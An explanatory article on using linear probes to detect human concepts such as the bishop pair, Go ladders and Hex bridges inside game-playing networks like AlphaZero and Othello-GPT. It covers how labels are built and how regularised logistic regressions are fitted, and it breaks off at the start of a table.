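# Linear probes for finding human concepts inside game-playing neural networks

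## What a linear probe is and why it is used on game-playing networks

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a human concept from the numbers inside a trained neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has computed about its input on the way to its output, and since 2021 they have used them on networks that play chess, Go, Hex and Othello. For example, a chess player who still has both bishops is said to have the "bishop pair", which most players consider a small advantage. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for this concept inside AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They fed its network positions from human games, recorded the numbers that one stage of the network produced for each position, and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to a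 label that was 1 if the side to move had both bishops and 0 if it did not. They then tested the same weighted sum on positions they had not used to fit it.

A neural network is made up of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes on the results, which are called its activations for a given input. A frozen network is a trained network whose weights stay unchanged while researchers study it. A linear probe has its own weights, one for each activation in the chosen layer, plus a constant, and fitting the probe adjusts only these. A concept here is a property of a game position that people name and use, written as a function that gives every position a label or a number.

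Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the fitting as a problem in geometry. Treat the activations for one position as the coordinates of a single point, so that a thousand positions make a cloud of a thousand points. The probe gives each point the score

w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant, usually called the bias. A positive score means "concept present" and a negative one "concept absent". Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the fitting produced weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −3. A position with activations (4, 1) would score 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the probe would predict a bishop pair. A position with activations (1, 2) would score −3, and the probe would predict none. Between them runs the straight line on which the score is exactly zero. The weights fix the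 direction of that line, since w points at right angles to it, and the bias fixes how far it lies from the origin. In a real layer with thousands of activations the line becomes a flat surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, a hyperplane, but the arithmetic is the same.

A concept is linearly decodable from a layer if a weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts it on positions that were not used to fit the weights. If the activations for bishop-pair positions formed a tight ball surrounded by those for other positions, no flat boundary could separate the two groups, although a curved one could. Real cases are rarely all or nothing, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts a concept as linearly represented if some choice of weights and bias keeps the average error at or below a stated level. The definition also fixes the network,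 the layer, the exact wording of the concept and the set of inputs, because the answer can change with any of them. "AlphaZero represents the bishop pair" is therefore shorthand for a claim about one layer of one trained network, tested on one set of positions.

A linear probe can also predict concepts that are not yes-or-no. For a quantity, such as the difference in material between the two sides, the weighted sum is the estimate. For a property with several possible states, such as whether an Othello square is empty, holds one player's disc, or holds the other's, the probe uses a separate list of weights to score each state and predicts the state with the highest score.

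### The networks

AlphaZero's chess network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every move and a forecast of the result. The input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Twelve of them mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns now stand. Others encode castling rights, repetitions and the positions after the previous seven half-moves. The whole stack is always oriented from the perspective of the side to move. Twenty layers follow, each a "residual block" that adds a correction to the previous layer's activations. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations in all, so a probe on any one layer has 16,384 weights and a bias.

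After the twentieth layer, the network splits into two "heads". The policy head outputs move probabilities, and the value head outputs the expected result. In an actual game, a procedure outside the network called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses the move. It explores possible continuations, using the two heads' outputs to decide which lines to follow and how good the resulting positions are. AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from the network and the search together. A probe examines only the network, so McGrath and colleagues describe their subject as the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's chess, leaving out the search's calculation.

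Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays games against itself, running 800 search simulations before each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy head better matches the search's move probabilities and its value head better matches the final results, and the improved network plays the next games. In the chess study, training ran for a million steps, and the researchers saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. They probed these checkpoints to study when in training a concept appeared, as well as in which layer.

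*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model whose vocabulary consists of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Its input is a list of the moves played so far. It never receives a picture of the board or a statement of the rules, and its training rewards predicting a legal next move, whether good or bad. The larger of its two training sets consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy. After training on these games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this, because the error rate on test games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter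 of all possible games. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network and contrasted its training objective with that of AlphaZero, which is trained to win.

AlphaZero receives the location of every piece as input, so finding those locations in its layers reveals nothing new. The interesting concepts are those it has to compute from them, such as a threat of checkmate. In Othello-GPT, the board itself is the interesting concept, because the network receives only the list of moves. Each Othello move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a disc's colour depends on everything played after it, and the network can use the position only by reconstructing it from the moves. A good probe score in AlphaZero is evidence about concepts that might help a player win, while one in Othello-GPT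 is evidence about what the network computes to predict legal moves, not about strategy.

Some networks fall between these types. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) probes two Go networks. One is such a mix, since it takes in a board, as AlphaZero does, but learned by imitating the moves in 228,000 games. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

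### From image classifiers to board games

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for networks that sort photographs into categories. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine to take readings without affecting its operation, and they prevented the fitting of the probes from changing the network. They chose a linear model partly because its fitting problem is convex, with no false optimum where the procedure could get stuck. A difference between two layers' readings therefore reflects the layers and not luck in the fitting. On ResNet-50, a well-known image network with the same kind of residual blocks as AlphaZero's, the error rate fell almost steadily from 99% for a probe on the raw input to 31% for a probe after the last block. These probes predicted the categories the network was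 trained to predict, but Alain and Bengio pointed out that probes could use any labels, and so could test whether a given part of a network holds information about any chosen factor.

Language researchers took up that wider use. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the first such studies of language networks date from 2015, and the work flourished from 2016 to 2019. Researchers typically probed for parts of speech, the roles that words play in a sentence, and sentence length. One much-cited result was that grammatical information, such as part of speech, is clearest in the early layers of language models, while information about meaning, such as which words refer to the same thing, is clearer in later layers.

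Three groups then applied the method to board games at nearly the same time. The chess study, by McGrath and colleagues, appeared in November 2021. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues probed an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. They presented their work as a transfer of tools from language research. Tomlin, He and Klein did the same for Go, taking many of their concepts from a new source, written comments on games. The Hex and Go teams each describe the other two studies as concurrent, and the chess team describes the Hex study that way too, so the three studies are separate tests of a common idea. Othello-GPT followed in October 2022. The technique is still used on newer architectures. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of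 Chess* (2025) fits logistic regressions, a standard form of linear probe, to an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level.

### Why games suit the method

Probing needs many labelled examples, and in a game a short program can often generate them. It can use the rules and the position to determine unambiguously whether a player has both bishops or whether a given Othello square is black. In language research, people often have to label sentences by hand, and they make mistakes and disagree. Some game concepts are hard to label by program, though. Nobody has a satisfactory rule for *sente*, a Go term for holding the initiative, and "king safety" in chess depends partly on judgement.

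Players have also named many concepts over the years, so a researcher who wants to compare a network with human understanding starts with a ready list. Older chess engines score a position by adding up hand-written terms for material, mobility, passed pawns, threats and other features, each of which is a human concept already turned into code. Hex has fewer named patterns. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them, placed so that if the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and complete the connection.

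The main reason for using AlphaZero in the chess study was that it had never seen a human game. Earlier work had found recognisable human concepts in image and language networks, but those networks had learned from human photographs and text, and image classifiers had also learned from categories that people had chosen, so the concepts might have come from the data. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which rules out that explanation, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes it as an ideal independent test for this reason. The test was not fully independent of people, who designed the input grids, with a separate grid for each type of piece, and chose both the concepts to look for and the human games that supplied the test positions. None of this could have taught the network about king safety, but a probe can find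 only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

Finally, games let researchers measure how well a network plays. The imitation-trained Go network reached a rating of about 1900 on a public server, so its strength can be compared with that of human players. Hex allows a stricter test, because computers can play small boards perfectly and researchers can construct positions that only a player who exploits a certain pattern will win. They can then compare what a network encodes with what it does.

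### Presence, accessibility and use

Saying that a network "has" a concept can mean that the information is present somewhere in its activations, that a simple calculation can extract it, or that the network uses it when picking a move. A probe's score measures how well a simple calculation can extract the information, and is only indirect evidence about whether the information is present or used.

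Presence turns out to be the least informative of these, because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a quantity Z₂ depends on X only through Z₁, then

I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Applied to a network, it implies that no layer can hold more information about a concept than the layer before it. A chess position settles whether the side to move has the bishop pair, so the input already contains the complete answer, and later layers can only preserve it or lose part of it. The same goes for far harder concepts, such as whether there is a threat of mate. What the layers can do is change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same picture file printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The code has lost nothing, but nobody would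 spot the lion in time to run.

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a network's activations can predict a concept. If the probe predicts the concept well on new positions, the activations must contain information about it. A low score does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. Information that is accessible to a probe also may not be as accessible to the network's next layer. A probe on AlphaZero combines activations from all 64 squares at once, whereas each convolution, the basic operation inside the network's blocks, combines only squares within a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The network may therefore need several layers to combine information from across the board that the probe can combine in one step.

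A probe's score does not show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Lee and colleagues separate claims about how a representation forms, which concern the path from input to activations, from claims about how it is used, which concern the path from activations to output. A probe is fitted only to activations and labels, not to the network's moves. The decoded information may be what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. For example, positions with both bishops still on the board tend to come earlier in the game, so activations that track the total number of pieces would help to predict the bishop pair even in a network that does not represent the bishop pair itself. Tomlin and colleagues call linear probing "fundamentally a correlational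 method" for this reason. To show use, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the network's moves change as predicted.

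## Turning a human concept into labelled positions

To fit a probe, a researcher needs a set of positions and the correct answer for each one. The answers come from a function that somebody has to write down. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function from the network's input to a number:

c: ℝᵈ → ℝ

Here d is the number of values in the input, which is 7,616 for AlphaZero's 119 grids of 64 squares. The bishop-pair label is one such function, equal to 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

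A probe tests the function used to label positions, not a player's own idea of the concept, and two functions with the same name can differ. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) probed Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. They counted a side as having the bishop pair if it had exactly two bishops. A player with two dark-squared bishops, one of them promoted from a pawn, therefore has the pair under their rule but not under AlphaZero's. Such positions are so rare that the choice of rule hardly matters for the bishop pair, but it matters a great deal for "king safety", which has no agreed rule.

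The function takes only the position as input, so its labels do not depend on the network. McGrath and colleagues could label their positions once and use the same labels for every layer and every checkpoint. Researchers have obtained labels in five main ways, and in one of them the labels do depend on the network.

### Engine evaluation terms

The quickest way to get labels for complicated concepts is to take them from a chess engine. The public interface of Stockfish 8, an older version of a well-known open-source engine, gives a separate score for each hand-written term in its evaluation. McGrath and colleagues used 93 of these scores. They cover 13 broad topics, including material, pawn structure, how well each side's knights, bishops, rooks and queens are placed, mobility, threats, king safety and the total evaluation. Many have one value for each side and a third for the difference,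 for example

threats (total) = threats (White) − threats (Black)

There are also separate middlegame and endgame values, and a "phased" value that weights the two by how far the game has progressed. The team concentrated on the phased differences, which Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. They chose version 8 because earlier writing about AlphaZero's style had used that version for comparison. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also takes concept values from Stockfish 8, to measure how a network's preferred moves would change a position.

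These labels take almost no effort to produce and cover ideas that would take a long time to program from scratch. They also depend on choices people made about how the engine scores positions. Stockfish's king-safety score combines the number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king, the shelter around it and the pawns nearby, with a penalty for a king on a side of the board without pawns. Somebody chose how much each factor counts. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would give different scores, so McGrath and colleagues call their choice of "ground truth" arbitrary. They add that no grandmaster's judgement would match Stockfish's scores either.

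When the labels come from Stockfish's evaluation, a low probe score is hard to interpret. Suppose a network detects every threat on the board but gives an attacked rook less weight than Stockfish does. If its activations hold a separate number for each threat, a linear probe can reweight those numbers to match Stockfish's total. If they hold only the network's own total, the probe cannot recover Stockfish's and will score poorly on "threats", even though the network detects them all. One way to tell whether a network misses threats or only weights them differently is to probe for the factual parts of the concept individually, such as whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen.

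### Hand-written rules

McGrath and colleagues defined another 116 concepts at this more specific level. These include forks, pins, isolated pawns, passed pawns and contested open files (columns without pawns on which both sides have a rook or queen). To label some concepts, the program must try out moves. For example, a position contains a "mate threat" if the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the side to move passed.

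Jiao and colleagues used only rules of this kind. Their 172 yes-or-no concepts include 40 that follow the AlphaZero study and 128 for whether a piece has more attackers than defenders, one for each side on each of the 64 squares. They excluded labels that required a search through future moves or a second trained model, so that a position's labels would stay fixed while they varied the player rating given to Maia-2. As a result, their list leaves out planning over several moves.

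Anyone can check a label produced by a rule, but the rule may be cruder than the concept it stands for. In Jiao and colleagues' list, a king is in danger if the other side attacks at least five of the squares next to it. This rule has none of the hidden weightings in Stockfish's score, but a king with four attacked squares around it gets the same label as a king with none.

Go is harder to capture in rules than chess, and Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules for only four of its concepts:

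- A *wall* is an unbroken row or column of at least four stones of one colour.
- A *cut* is a move that stops the opponent from connecting two separate groups on the next turn. The stone played must have at least two liberties, meaning empty points next to it or its group, so that the opponent cannot capture it at once.
- An *eye* is a connected empty region completely surrounded by stones of one colour. The rule allows no enemy stones inside the region, so it misses eyes that contain dead stones, which are still on the board but certain to be captured.
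- A *ladder* is a chase across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it.

Strong players can usually see who will win a ladder, so they rarely play it out and the full pattern seldom appears in real games. The researchers therefore labelled moves that would start or continue a ladder. Such a move fills the only liberty of a friendly group and leaves the group with exactly two. Their "ladder" probe is thus meant to detect an opportunity to run, not the zigzag of stones that a Go book would show. The researchers did not attempt rules for vaguer terms such as *sente* or "influence".

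### Synthetic boards

With engine terms and rules, a researcher labels existing positions. For Hex, Lovering and colleagues instead started with the label and constructed a board to fit it. Their nine concepts are known patterns, or templates. Besides the bridge, they include larger connections in the middle of the board, connections from a piece to an edge, two patterns that arise in Hex ladders, and two kinds of empty cell that are not worth filling. One kind, the "dead" cell, cannot affect the result whichever player fills it.

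Their program made each positive example by placing a template somewhere on an empty 9-by-9 board and scattering enemy pieces at random. It made each negative example by matching the statistics of the positive boards but moving the template's own pieces to random cells. It generated 2,500 boards for each concept. Both kinds of board have similar numbers of pieces, so a probe cannot succeed by counting pieces, as it partly can with the bishop pair in real games.

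The program also made two versions of every concept. In the long-term version, the template stands alone, so using it helps but does not win the game immediately. In the short-term version, additional pieces connect the template to the edges of the board, and using it correctly is enough to win. Real games would rarely provide thousands of matched examples of each version.

The drawback is that randomly scattered pieces do not look like a position from a game between competent players. Scrambling a template can also recreate it by accident. On an otherwise empty 9-by-9 board, 176 of the 3,240 possible pairs of cells form a bridge, so two pieces placed at random will do so about 5% of the time. Some labels will be wrong unless the program checks for these cases.

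### Human comments and expert selection

Researchers can label positions for *sente* without defining it, by looking for where players use the word. Tomlin and colleagues took their comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran from 1994 to 2016, where stronger players reviewed submitted games move by move. The collection has 9,524 games on full-sized boards, with 458,182 comments. The researchers searched the comments for terms from an online Go glossary and kept the 30 most frequent. A position's label for *sente* is 1 if its comment contains the word and 0 otherwise.

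This makes it possible to label positions for concepts that nobody knows how to program, including *aji* (possibilities left in a position) and "thickness" (the strength of a group of stones). But some of the words also have everyday meanings. "Up" and "down" can refer to the centre and edge of the board, "point" can mean a location or the score, and *me*, a Japanese word for an eye, is spelled like the English pronoun.

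A more serious problem is that comments are an unreliable record of what is on the board. Half of them are 14 words or shorter. Reviewers often leave out obvious features, such as an eye or an *atari* (a threat to capture on the next move), because the player can already see them. They also mention features that are not there, for example when discussing a move that nobody played. Both habits produce label noise, meaning incorrect labels.

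Label noise limits a probe's score however good the network is. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 positions contain an atari, and reviewers mention atari in 10% of those 400 and in 1% of the rest. Of the 46 positions labelled "atari", 40 really contain one, but so do 360 of the 954 labelled "no atari". ROC AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A detector that identified every position correctly would score only about 0.75 against these labels.

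The general formula, if whether a reviewer mentions the feature depends only on whether it is present, is

measured AUC = 0.5 + (p − q) × (true AUC − 0.5)

where p is the share of positions labelled "yes" that really contain the feature, and q is the share of those labelled "no" that do. In the example, p is 0.87 and q is 0.38. A probe with a true AUC of 0.9 would therefore appear to score 0.70. More comments of the same kind would not help, because the test labels would be just as noisy. Noise of this sort shrinks the differences between layers but does not change their order, so a comparison of layers can survive labels that make the scores themselves look poor.

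Real reviewers are less random than this. They are more likely to mention an atari that decides the game, so a probe can beat the ceiling by learning which ataris reviewers consider worth mentioning, and it is then partly predicting their habits. Tomlin and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their scores for rules and for words to noise in the comments, so a low score for a word is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

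Experts can also pick out examples directly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* uses the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 chess positions that experts sorted by strategic theme. The study keeps six themes, including centre control, knight outposts, and open files and diagonals, and drops those that overlap or belong to the endgame. It adds 240 new positions, 40 for each theme, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings don't help. Annotators rated above 2200, roughly master strength, labelled these positions.

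Experts can recognise good centre control without reducing it to a formula, and their labels contain fewer careless errors than those made by searching comments for keywords. But their time is expensive, and 40 positive examples are very few for a probe with 1,024 weights. The Chess960 positions are also meant to illustrate their themes clearly, whereas ordinary games contain many borderline cases. A position filed under one theme may also contain another. A board chosen for its knight outpost can easily have an open file, so using it as a negative example of "open files" would mislabel it.

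### The agent's own future behaviour

All of these labels describe the board or what people say about it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead labelled positions by what the network would later do. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

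The concept "box push direction" gives every square one of five labels. If the player will push a box off the square later in the episode, the label is the direction of the next such push: up, down, left or right. Otherwise, the label is "never". A second concept labels squares in the same way, using the direction from which the player will next step onto the square. The labels can change with every move, and the researchers could fill them in only after the episode had ended.

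Such labels need no human judgement and are correct by construction, since they record what happened. They also let researchers test whether the network's activations contain information about moves it has yet to make, which labels describing only the current board cannot do. But these labels depend on the network as well as the input, because two networks facing the same puzzle may push a box in different directions and so give the same square different labels. Bush and colleagues therefore had to build a new dataset for every training checkpoint they studied. When a probe's score rises between checkpoints, the positions and correct labels have changed along with the network's activations.

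A few of the chess study's custom concepts record whether a capture on a particular square "happens next move" in the game the position came from. These labels depend on a human player's decision. Two players may choose differently in the same position, so even a perfect reading of the board could not always predict the label.

### From labels to a dataset

Most concepts are absent from most positions. If 3% of positions contain a certain fork, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 97% of the time. The usual remedy is class balancing, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Jiao and colleagues collected up to 5,000 of each and cut the larger group to the size of the smaller. McGrath and colleagues also balanced their yes-or-no concepts, which left the rarest with 50,363 training positions, compared with 100,000 for the most common.

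A score on balanced data does not show how well the probe would work in ordinary games. Suppose it gets 90% of positives and 90% of negatives right. In 1,000 ordinary positions, 30 of them with the fork, it would detect 27 of the forks and produce 97 false positives. Most squares in Bush and colleagues' data are labelled "never", and they kept this imbalance but chose a different measure of success.

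Duplicate positions can also inflate a score, because a probe tested on positions it was fitted to could do well by memorising them. McGrath and colleagues took every position from 100,000 randomly chosen games in the ChessBase archive of human play. These included repeats, since all normal games begin from the same position and popular openings recur thousands of times. The team removed the repeats by comparing the positions' FEN strings, a standard one-line notation for a chess position. They then sampled individual positions, not whole games, so a probe could still be fitted to one position and tested on another one move away. The Sokoban study used separate sets of puzzles for fitting and testing.

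Lastly, a researcher has to decide whose games to take positions from. AlphaZero trained on games against itself, but McGrath and colleagues probed it with positions from human games. AlphaZero's own games changed as it improved, and so did how often each concept appeared in them. Because the human positions stayed fixed, the team could attribute any change in a probe's score to the network. However, the scores measure the network on positions that may differ from those it trained on.

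In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained networks on 4-by-5 and 6-by-6 chess boards, for which no archive of human games exists, so they generated their own positions. They had all their saved checkpoints play one another, with some randomness added to the moves, and sampled positions until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept. The supply of positions was practically unlimited, and mixing many checkpoints kept the data from favouring the one under study. They warn, however, that generated examples must resemble the positions a network encounters in actual use, or peculiarities of the artificial data may prevent the probe from detecting a concept.

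## Fitting a logistic regression to each frozen layer

Once the positions have labels, the fitting procedure is much the same for every game:

1. Run every position through the frozen network.
2. Store the activations of one layer. For AlphaZero this means 16,384 numbers for each of about 100,000 positions, or 6.6 gigabytes per layer at four bytes per number.
3. Arrange each position's activations as a single list, z. *Flattening* writes out a whole grid of activations as one long list. *Pooling* produces a shorter list, for example by averaging over several parts of the layer.
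4. Standardise each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training positions only.
5. Fit the weights and bias to the labels of the training positions.
6. Repeat for every concept and every layer, with new weights each time.

Standardising matters because most researchers fit probes with a penalty on large weights. If one activation ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 0.1, the second needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect, so the penalty would discourage its use because of its scale. The means and standard deviations must come from the training positions, or information about the test positions would leak into the fitting. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) follow this procedure in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, where they probe language models for common mistakes in school mathematics. Some studies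 don't standardise. The formulas of McGrath and colleagues use AlphaZero's activations unchanged, although the network clips them all to between 0 and 15.

Tomlin and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every combination of feature, layer and cross-validation fold, counting the raw board as a layer. Jiao and colleagues needed 3,784 probes to cover 172 concepts, two layers and 11 rating bands. But each probe takes little compute, and the network has to process each position only once, because researchers can reuse its stored activations for any number of concepts.

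### The model and its loss

Logistic regression turns the probe's score into a probability that the concept is present:

p = sigmoid(w · z + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5. In the earlier bishop-pair example, the position with a score of 4 gets a probability of 0.98, and the one with a score of −3 gets 0.05.

Fitting requires a measure of how wrong these probabilities are. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. For a position with label y, which is 1 or 0, it is

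L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. If the concept is present, the loss is −log p. This is 0.01 when the probe gives a probability of 0.99 but 4.6 when it gives 0.01, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

To reduce the loss, the fitting procedure needs its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. By the chain rule, this is the product of three factors. The loss changes with p at the rate (p − y) / [p(1 − p)], p changes with the score at the rate p(1 − p), and the score changes with the weights at the rate z. The p(1 − p) terms cancel, leaving

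gradient for the weights = (p − y)z

gradient for the bias = p − y

Each update moves the weights and bias a small distance against the gradient. Suppose a layer has two activations, a position has z = (1.0, 0.5) and label 1, and the weights and bias all start at zero. One update with a step size of 1 goes as follows:

- The score is 0, so p = 0.50 and the loss is −log 0.50 = 0.69.
- The error p − y is −0.50, so the gradient is (−0.50, −0.25) for the weights and −0.50 for the bias.
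- Subtracting the gradient gives w = (0.50, 0.25) and b = 0.50.
- The new score is 0.50 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.50 = 1.125, so p is about 0.75 and the loss about 0.28.

The first weight moved twice as far as the second because its activation was twice as large. A second update would raise the probability only to about 0.84, since the error is now smaller.

In practice, the procedure averages the gradient over many positions and takes many steps. Bush and colleagues used batches of 16 positions, a step size of 0.001 and ten passes through the data. Kavuri and colleagues used L-BFGS, which needs fewer steps because it estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. The choice of method should matter little, because cross-entropy for a linear probe is convex.

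### Several classes and numeric concepts

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on the written moves of 16 million chess games, then probed it for the contents of each square. A square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour. The probe turns its 13 scores, one for each state, into probabilities with the softmax function:

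pₖ = exp(wₖ · z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + bⱼ)

These probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The loss is −log of the probability given to the correct state, and the gradient for the weights of state k is (pₖ − yₖ)z, where yₖ is 1 for the correct state and 0 for the others. If all the weights start at zero, every state gets a probability of 1/13, and the first update raises the score of the correct state and lowers the other 12. With two states, softmax gives the same model as logistic regression.

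For a numeric concept, the usual loss is the squared difference between the probe's estimate, w · z + b, and the label y, as in least-squares regression. Its gradient with respect to w, 2(estimate − y)z, again multiplies the error by the activations.

Probing for a numeric concept is sometimes more informative when the probe separates two classes instead of predicting the number. Karvonen first used regression to predict White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from activations between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, but most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a probe could achieve a small error by guessing near the middle. Karvonen therefore fitted a second probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. This test was clearer but also easier, because it left out the players in between.

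### Why AlphaZero's probes need a penalty

A probe on a whole AlphaZero layer has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 weights. Unless the activations contain exact redundancies, such a probe could perfectly fit any yes-or-no labels for 16,385 positions, even if the labels were random.

With 100,000 training positions, there are about six per weight. This makes it practically impossible for a probe to fit coin flips perfectly, but it can still partly fit noise. If the labels were random numbers, least squares without a penalty would explain, on average, about 16% of their variance on the training positions, because the number of weights, 16,384, is about 16% of 100,000. On new positions, it would probably do worse than always guessing the average. The rarest yes-or-no concept had only about three training positions per weight.

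Cross-entropy has a further problem when a probe can separate the two classes perfectly. Once it does, doubling the weights and bias makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing without limit. This would happen in the worked example because it has only one position.

Regularisation addresses both problems by adding a penalty on the size of the weights:

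total = average loss + λ × penalty

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. λ sets the penalty's strength, and researchers usually choose it by testing several values on validation data. Some software uses an inverse setting called C, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Jiao and colleagues used an L1 penalty and tried C values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, while Kavuri and colleagues used an L2 penalty with C fixed at 1.

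L2 pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks, and few weights become exactly zero. L1 pulls equally hard at every size, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the average loss at a rate greater than λ. Most weights in a large layer can therefore end up at zero.

Suppose two activations are exact copies of each other and the probe's weights on them must add up to 2. The L2 penalty is 4 if all the weight is on one activation and 2 if it is split evenly, so L2 spreads the weight across both. The L1 penalty is 2 either way. If the activations are only near-copies and one is slightly more useful, L1 tends to put all the weight on that one, while L2 keeps some on both.

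An L1 probe is easier to read because it leaves a short list of activations to inspect. McGrath and colleagues found it striking that a small fraction of each layer's neurons could predict many concepts accurately, and took this as a sign that AlphaZero's channels (the 256 grids of activations in each layer) specialise. The result shows that a few neurons are enough to predict a concept, but not that AlphaZero stores the concept only in those neurons, because the L1 penalty would have discarded any others that carried nearly the same information.

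Using L1 therefore assumes that a few activations carry the concept. An L1 probe can miss a concept that the network spreads thinly over many. The assumption fits at least one game network well. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of a Sokoban network and found 20 that each mark squares from which a box will move in a particular direction. They could read the network's plan directly from such channels, without a probe. But three of the 20 were for "up" and six for "down", so an L1 probe that kept only the best channel for each direction would miss some of the channels that store the plan.

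### The AlphaZero objective

McGrath and colleagues used L1 penalties throughout. For numeric concepts, they chose the weights and bias that minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

where N is the number of training positions, cₙ is the concept's value in position n, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For yes-or-no concepts, they minimised

(1/N) Σₙ (sigmoid(w · zₙ + b) − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

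The λ values tried were 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for numeric concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts. Both formulas penalise the bias as well as the weights, whereas many implementations penalise only the weights.

The yes-or-no formula has the same form of prediction as logistic regression but a different loss, squared error instead of cross-entropy. This changes which positions influence the fit. The p(1 − p) terms no longer cancel, so the gradient for one position, leaving out the penalty, is

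2(p − y) p(1 − p)z

Suppose the concept is present but the probe gives it a probability of 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the number multiplying z in the gradient is −0.99. Under squared error it is about −0.02, so this position changes the weights only about a fiftieth as much. This can help if the label is wrong, because the weights shift little to fit one bad example, but it makes training slow to correct a serious mistake when the label is right.

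Squared error after a sigmoid is also not convex, so the fitting can stop at a solution that is not the best one. McGrath and colleagues argue that because they fitted every probe in the same way, any difference in accuracy between layers or checkpoints must come from AlphaZero's representations. That argument would be stronger with cross-entropy, because a small difference could now reflect where the fitting stopped. This probably doesn't explain their broad patterns, which were similar when they trained and probed AlphaZero a second time. The logistic regressions in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* have the same L1 penalty on weights and bias, but avoid this problem by using cross-entropy.

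The penalty limits how large a probe's weights can be. A yes-or-no probe with its weights and bias at zero predicts 0.5 everywhere, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 and no penalty. The best probe's error plus penalty can't be higher than 0.25, so the absolute values of its weights and bias can add up to at most 2.5 with λ = 0.1 and 25 with λ = 0.01. Since activations can be as high as 15, a total of 2.5 allows a few influential weights. Spread evenly over all 16,384 activations, it would give each a weight of about 0.00015.

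### What the probe receives as input

A probe's input can be a whole layer or a small part of one. The weight counts below leave out biases.

| Network | Input to the probe | Numbers in the input | Possible answers | Weights |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
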